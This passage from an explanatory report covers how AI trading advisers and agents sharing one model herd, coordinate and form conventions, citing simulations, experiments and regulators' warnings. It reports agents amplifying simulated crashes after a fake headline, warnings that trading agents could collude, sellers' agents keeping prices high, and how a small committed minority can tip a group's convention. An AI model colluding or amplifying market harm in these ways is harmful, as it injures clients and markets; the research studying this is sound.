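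Varying the rules means giving advisers different limits and different ways of measuring risk. For example, one might measure volatility over the past week and another over three months, so that they react to the same shock at different times. Each client still has protection against large losses.

Spreading trades over several days resembles the jitter that computers add to retries. The delay gives other buyers time to arrive, so prices fall less, although a delay alone wouldn't change how many shares the advisers want to sell. The cap directly limits the advisers' trades to 10% of the market's normal daily volume once they pass 20%. Used alone, the cap applied on about 15% of days, which would often interfere with ordinary trading. With the other two remedies in place, it applied on fewer than 1% of days.

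The best remedy depends on which rule the advisers follow. When every adviser had a volatility target, varying the rules reduced severe falls by 65%, while slower trading reduced them by only 19%. When every adviser had a drawdown rule, slower trading reduced severe falls by 34%, and varying the rules had no clear effect. Slower trading can't stop a volatility target from reacting to turbulence that the advisers didn't cause. It helps more with drawdown rules because they produce very large sales, which can be spread out. Clients' portfolios also differ, so they already reach the 15% limit on different days, even under the same rule.

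The three remedies together had no measurable cost to clients. They reduced severe falls by 59% to 70% when Kohli varied other assumptions, such as how quickly prices recover after a sale.

To reduce crowding in single shares, Kohli recommends more varied models and more personal advice. The simulation supports more personal advice better than more varied models. Among advisers that acted strongly on their views, more personal advice reduced crowding by about 15%, while having ten equal providers reduced it by about 5%, which could be chance. The three remedies aimed at trading reduced it by 24% in the main case.

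### When the model itself sells into a fall

Kohli's advisers follow fixed equations and don't run on language models, so their risk rules are the same whichever provider they use. A language model might sell in a falling market even without such a rule. Using several providers could then help, if another company's model would hold on to its shares.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran simulated markets in which 20 agents shared one model, and repeated this with different models. The agents tended to expect recent price changes to continue. They also acted on their expectations more consistently than human investors, who often predict a fall and then do nothing. Price bubbles shrank when the agents' instructions were designed to suppress particular biases, and grew when the instructions encouraged those biases. A company could therefore make its AI advisers more or less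 steady by rewording their instructions.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how three language models traded and then simulated a market of agents that made the same decisions. A simulated crash based on the one in May 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% with 400 agents running on a model that sold when prices fell.

All three models also sold everything after one fake headline, so a mix of them would have offered no protection. That headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents. US exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moves too far too fast, but this pause didn't start in any of 300 runs with the headline.

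Automatic halts and strict loss limits removed both effects when software outside the model enforced them. However, Kohli's results suggest that the limits should differ between advisers, because advisers that reach the same loss limit at the same time may all sell at once.

### Why agents that rarely herd can still sell together

Other experiments suggest that AI could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on herding, using four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London.

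The traders take turns to buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal that points to the right value 70% of the time, and can also see the price and earlier trades. Traders herd if they would join the majority regardless of their own signal. The price adjusts fully to each trade in one version of the game and slowly in the other.

| | Finance professionals | Language models |
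|---|---|---|
| **Price adjusts fully:** followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| **Price adjusts fully:** herded | 5% | 0% |
| **Price adjusts slowly:** followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| **Price adjusts slowly:** herded | 6% | 0% |

The remaining decisions include staying out of the market, trading against the majority and following only one of the two signals.

The models traded independently partly by mistake. When the price adjusts slowly, earlier trades contain information that the price doesn't yet reflect, so joining the majority can be profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026), in a revised version of the paper, describe a case in which most earlier traders had bought and the price was 62. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored those trades and valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. When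 the researchers told the models when herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions. A company that trained its agents to maximize profit might therefore bring herding back.

Low herding is compatible with the high correlation that Ross and colleagues found, because agents can interpret the same information in the same way without copying one another. In this game, each agent follows a separate signal, so many of their errors cancel out. But if they all read the same report, they can all make the same wrong trade, like the depositors' agents that misread news about a bank.

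In Hansen and Lee's own experiment, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet all made the same error without following one another. Hansen and Lee changed the colors of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. The agents then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good news, although the instructions explained the colors. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not make this error.

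Real advisers have some private information, such as a client's age and savings goals, but they get most of their news about companies and the economy from the same public sources. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's reliance on private information could make reactions to news more varied, but that would require the agents' information to differ. They deliberately left out the effects of many traders sharing one model. They also used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

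### How much money AI advisers control

None of these studies measures what AI advisers do with real clients' money. Kohli notes that large-scale data on their combined trades doesn't yet exist, so the share of the market they manage is an assumption. The simulation also covers only 20 large companies and represents all other investors with a formula. Real traders might soften a fall in prices by buying when the advisers sell, or deepen it by selling ahead of them.

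In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, which Kohli cites, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, a brokerage popular with small investors, had more than 150,000 accounts set up for trading by AI agents by September. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders at large investment firms expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep people in trading jobs for a while.

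### What regulators and economists have proposed

Regulators have issued more warnings than rules. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading agents could make markets more volatile if they reacted in unison, and that new regulation might be necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that such agents could also collude and make shares harder to trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In the United States, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated trading by AI agents.

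Some official warnings about AI and markets concern other problems. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) describes warnings from three regulatory bodies that focused on high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks.

The economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that monitoring can't remove the risk of a fault in a widely shared model, so regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives their own views, and the numbers in its mathematical model are illustrative. Their proposal is consistent with Kohli's finding that a fault at one provider does less damage when that provider serves fewer advisers, but it wouldn't stop advisers on different models from following the same risk rule.

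In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual conference at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) proposes dividing markets into segments so that people could keep trading if AI trading failed. Brunnermeier also recommends that regulators' stress tests include a scenario with AI traders, and doubts that emergency switches and trading halts would work as well as people expect.

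Kohli proposes that regulators track the advisers' combined trades. In simulated markets, an index combining those trades with public prices and an estimate of how much trading moves prices predicted 56% of the variation in later severe falls, while the concentration of providers predicted none. Ordinary volatility would also be a poor warning sign, since it rose only from 19.5% a year without AI advisers to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. Companies could report only their total trades, with a little random noise added to protect clients' privacy. With ten million clients, a trading cap based on these noisy totals worked as well as one based on exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise often triggered the cap unnecessarily.

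## How shared models help agents coordinate

Two agents arranging a meeting for their users need to choose the same place. If they can't talk to each other to agree on one, running on the same model makes them more likely to choose the same place anyway. In other situations, making the same choice does harm, such as when every agent sells the same shares and their clients lose money.

### Focal points

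Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same whole number from 1 to 100 without communicating. If they chose at random, they would win 1% of the time. People often do better by choosing numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100 (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, 2026).

A focal point is an option that people or agents pick without communicating because it stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points in 1960. The Eiffel Tower is a focal point for two people who have agreed to meet in Paris but haven't chosen a place. In a game where both players must call the same side of a coin, most people call heads.

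Players can't find the focal point from the payoffs, because two players who both say 37 win as much as two who both say 1. They have to rely on something else they have in common, such as a language or a culture. Two copies of a model have much more in common than that. An option that stands out to one probably stands out to the other, so the answer that seems most obvious to one copy is a good guess at what its partner will say.

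### The probability of a match

If two agents choose independently, and each picks a given option with probability p, they both pick that option with probability p². Adding this up over all the options gives

Chance of a match = sum over options of p²

Suppose two agents independently choose among five meeting places. If both pick each place 20% of the time, they choose the same place 5 × 0.2² = 20% of the time. If both pick the train station 80% of the time and each of the other four places 5% of the time, they match 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 65% of the time.

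When two agents run on different models, the calculation uses the product of the two models' probabilities for each place instead of the square. Suppose the second model picks the museum 80% of the time and each of the other places, including the station, 5% of the time. Its copies also match one another 65% of the time, but the two models match each other only about 9% of the time, less often than if both picked at random.

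Matching is also harder in larger groups. If ten copies each pick the station 80% of the time, all ten meet there only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

### Copies, different models and people

The open-question experiment by Ballestero and colleagues included 301 people, who could earn a bonus, while the models' instructions only mentioned a reward. The table also shows match rates for pairs of different models.

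| How often two answers matched | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 9% | 4% |

When matching was the goal, copies of the same model beat people by 41 percentage points. Pairs of different models beat people by 22 points, so about half of the advantage didn't require a shared model. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, which may give them many of the same focal points.

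The models changed their usual answers when the instructions rewarded matching. When asked for any positive number, they most often said 7, and only 6% of their answers were 1. Under the instructions that rewarded matching, 79% were 1. Based on the published frequencies, the chance that two answers drawn from all the models together would match rose from about 26% to 64%.

Copies of a model sometimes agreed less often when they were trying to agree. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet gave the same answer 89% of the time when they were only asked to answer, but 79% when they were trying to agree. Their usual answers were already so uniform that guessing at a partner's answer may have led some copies to choose a different one. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted much better, agreeing 61% of the time when only asked to answer, 85% when trying to agree, and 12% when trying to differ. Copies of Gemma 3 27B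 agreed at least 92% of the time in every version of the task, including the one that rewarded differing.

Aharon and colleagues found a smaller advantage with multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the goal was to match, a group of open-weight models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often chose options with cultural meaning, while the models relied more on an option's position or on which one seemed central.

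More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, which varied because the researchers had shuffled the lists. Agents that see the same list in the same order might match more often than this test suggests. Models from the same family matched substantially more often. Telling the models to choose the most culturally relevant option raised their results to the human level or above.

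Agents may also need to coordinate with people. In another of the team's tests, a model and a person each chose which of them should get each disk on a board. If they agreed, that player got the disk's value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of it. Telling the smaller model, GPT-oss-20B, to choose what would stand out to people raised the person's average payoff from 18.8 to 26.4. But it lowered the model's payoff from 28.5 to 24.3, so a user might not want an agent with this instruction.

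### How a convention forms

An agent that deals with many partners needs a choice that works with all of them. A convention, such as driving on the right, is a shared way of doing something that the group could have done equally well another way. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents that meet only in pairs can develop a convention.

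Researchers had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, with all the agents in a group running on the same model. In each turn, the researchers paired two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its own last five turns, but its instructions didn't mention a larger group.

At first, few pairs of agents chose the same letter, but one letter then spread until every agent used it. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models and longer with the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

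Memory helps explain how a small lead grows. Suppose 60% of agents use the letter Q, the rest use M, and each agent next uses whichever letter was more common among its last five partners. Q is the more common letter in 68% of groups of five partners, so 68% of agents use it next. After five more partners each, the share rises to 81%, and after another five, to 95%. If each agent copied only its latest partner, Q's share would stay at 60% on average.

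### A preference that appears only in groups

Over many runs, some letters won much more often than others, even on models whose agents showed no preference in their first turn.

In a two-letter game, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in the first turn, which is consistent with no preference. By the third turn, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The increase came from how they reacted to particular histories. Among agents that had failed in both earlier turns, those that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time.

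The shared policy had this bias from the start, but testing one agent without any history couldn't reveal it. Interaction between agents then produced the histories in which the bias affected their behavior.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested 11 pairs of words on four models. Groups sometimes strengthened a single agent's preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference where a single agent had none. For example, single agents on all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his," but groups on Qwen and Phi settled on "her," while groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his."

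Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on the favored word 60% of the time. The share rose to 72% with ten agents, 98% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never settled on a word.

### How a minority overturns a convention

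Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a group could lose its convention. After every agent had settled on one letter, they added a committed minority of agents that always used the other letter. Once this minority was large enough, all the other agents switched.

The share of committed agents needed to make a group give up its letter ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B, or about one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama 2 70B, a majority. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Groups gave up a letter more easily when the model favored that letter less. Some groups on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the less favored letter without any committed agents.

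*Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the share of agents needed to change a convention becomes more predictable as groups grow from 100 to 10,000 agents. Someone who wanted to change a convention could therefore test copies of the model privately and estimate how many agents it would take. This would help both attackers and companies trying to replace a bad convention.

### Whether the models remember the game

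The models may have learned from the many published papers on the naming game. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the agents might only be reproducing known results. When they showed a model the instructions, it recognized a coordination game, recommended repeating any choice that had worked, and predicted rapid agreement. They also argued that agreement was trivial if agents kept the last letter that had matched.

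Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked models how many opponents each model faced, and every answer was one. The recommended strategy is to keep the first letter that works, but this would prevent the whole group from agreeing because different pairs would succeed with different letters. An agent also can't work out which letter should win just by recognizing the game, and the winning letters differed between models.

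They added that agents replaying a memorized result should have ignored the committed minority. The minority's influence rules out a fixed script, but not a remembered rule such as "use what recent partners used," which would also let a minority change the group's choice. The reply is more convincing about which convention wins than about where the agents' ability to adapt came from.

The distinction matters to users mainly in unfamiliar situations. Agents that learned to coordinate from papers about coordination can still arrange a meeting, but they might do worse on a problem unlike anything in their training.

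### Following a visible majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested groups in which every agent could see what all the others had chosen (*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, Science Advances, 2026). A 2024 preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, also describes the experiments.

At the start, half the agents in a group supported one arbitrary letter and half supported another. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the other agents' current choices and asked which letter it supported. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing. With 50 agents, groups running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

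For almost every model, one formula described the choices:

Chance of choosing the first letter = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here, m is the first letter's share minus the second letter's share, and the function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the others support the first letter, so m = 0.2. An agent with β = 0.5 chooses that letter about 55% of the time, so the lead shrinks. With β = 1, the agent chooses it about 60% of the time, which leaves the lead almost unchanged. With β = 3.75, the agent chooses it 82% of the time, and the lead grows quickly.

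Full agreement is harder to reach in larger groups. If everyone else agrees, the next agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew.

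By this measure, the largest group that could reliably reach unanimous agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. A group of 1,000 agents with β = 2 would rarely be unanimous, but about 98% of them would still agree, which is enough for many purposes.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the maximum size of a cohesive informal human group, which is a few hundred people. But the agents only read a list and don't maintain relationships as people in such a group do. De Marzo called majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*.

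This is herding because the agents copy choices they can see. The shared model determines how strongly they copy, but a group of different models could probably agree too if each had a high enough β. The next table shows how agreement depends on what agents can see.

| Experiment | What an agent sees of the others | What would happen if it saw nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | Nothing | Copies trying to match do so 72% of the time |
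| Naming game | The choices of its last five partners | No convention would form unless the model already favored a letter |
| Majority-following | Everyone's current choice | The group would stay about evenly split |

### What users gain

Agents that run on the same model can share a standard without being given one. Suppose agents at different companies exchange delivery dates, and nobody has told them which format to use. A date written as 03/04 could mean March 4 or April 3. If the agents are copies of one model that nearly always writes dates the same way, they will make fewer mistakes. In a large group, however, even a strong shared habit is less reliable than a written rule, because it is more likely that at least one agent will depart from the habit.

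Agents on the same model can also predict one another, and this sometimes helps them take different actions. Suppose a call between two agents drops. They won't reconnect if both call back, because both lines will be busy, or if both wait. Two copies with no way to tell themselves apart are likely to make the same choice and fail. But if both follow the rule that whoever placed the original call should call back, one calls and the other waits.

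Groups of agents are also easier to test when they share a model. In Flint and colleagues' two-word game, an agent that remembers five turns can have only 1,365 possible histories, including those shorter than five turns. The researchers recorded the model's probabilities for each history once, then used them to simulate thousands of agents without calling the model again. The simulations closely matched groups of real agents. A group with five models would need five sets of records, and the tester would also have to check how the models behave together. Real tasks have far more possible histories, so this shortcut works best for simple, repeated choices.

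What helps the agents match can still harm other people, as when sellers' agents all keep prices high.

### Conventions that are bad and hard to leave

Agents may settle on a convention because it is common, even when a better one is available. For example, programming agents could keep using an inefficient design because it already appears throughout a project's code, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*.

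De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups whose model favored one of two positions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions and added the model's own preference, h, to the earlier formula:

Chance of choosing the first position = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the position its model prefers about 60% of the time. If everyone else supports the other position, it chooses the preferred one only about 3% of the time. The group can therefore stay with a position that its model disfavors.

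With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs could produce this kind of trap, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. A strong enough preference prevented it. For example, groups running on Gemma always returned to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however they started.

A group can also stay in this trap after its cause is gone. In one test, researchers added 35 agents that never changed their position to a group of 50 regular agents. The regular agents changed their position and didn't change back after the 35 left. The researchers warn that small numbers of such agents can do this, but here they made up 41% of the combined group. On the energy question, even 225 of them had no lasting effect.

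Rewards for matching can keep a bad convention in place too. Suppose two agents each gain 1 when they both use an old file format, 2 when they both use a better new one, and nothing when their formats differ. If everyone uses the old format, an agent that switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. If a share x of possible partners uses the new format, switching gives an average of 2x and staying gives 1 − x, so switching is better only when x is more than one-third.

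A shared model makes this easier to fix, because its provider can switch many agents at once. If more than a third of all agents run on that model, the rest gain by switching too. But a gradual release would cause mismatches along the way, with half of all random pairs using different formats when half the agents have switched. For this kind of update, a provider would do better to test the new version thoroughly and then switch all its agents on a date announced in advance.
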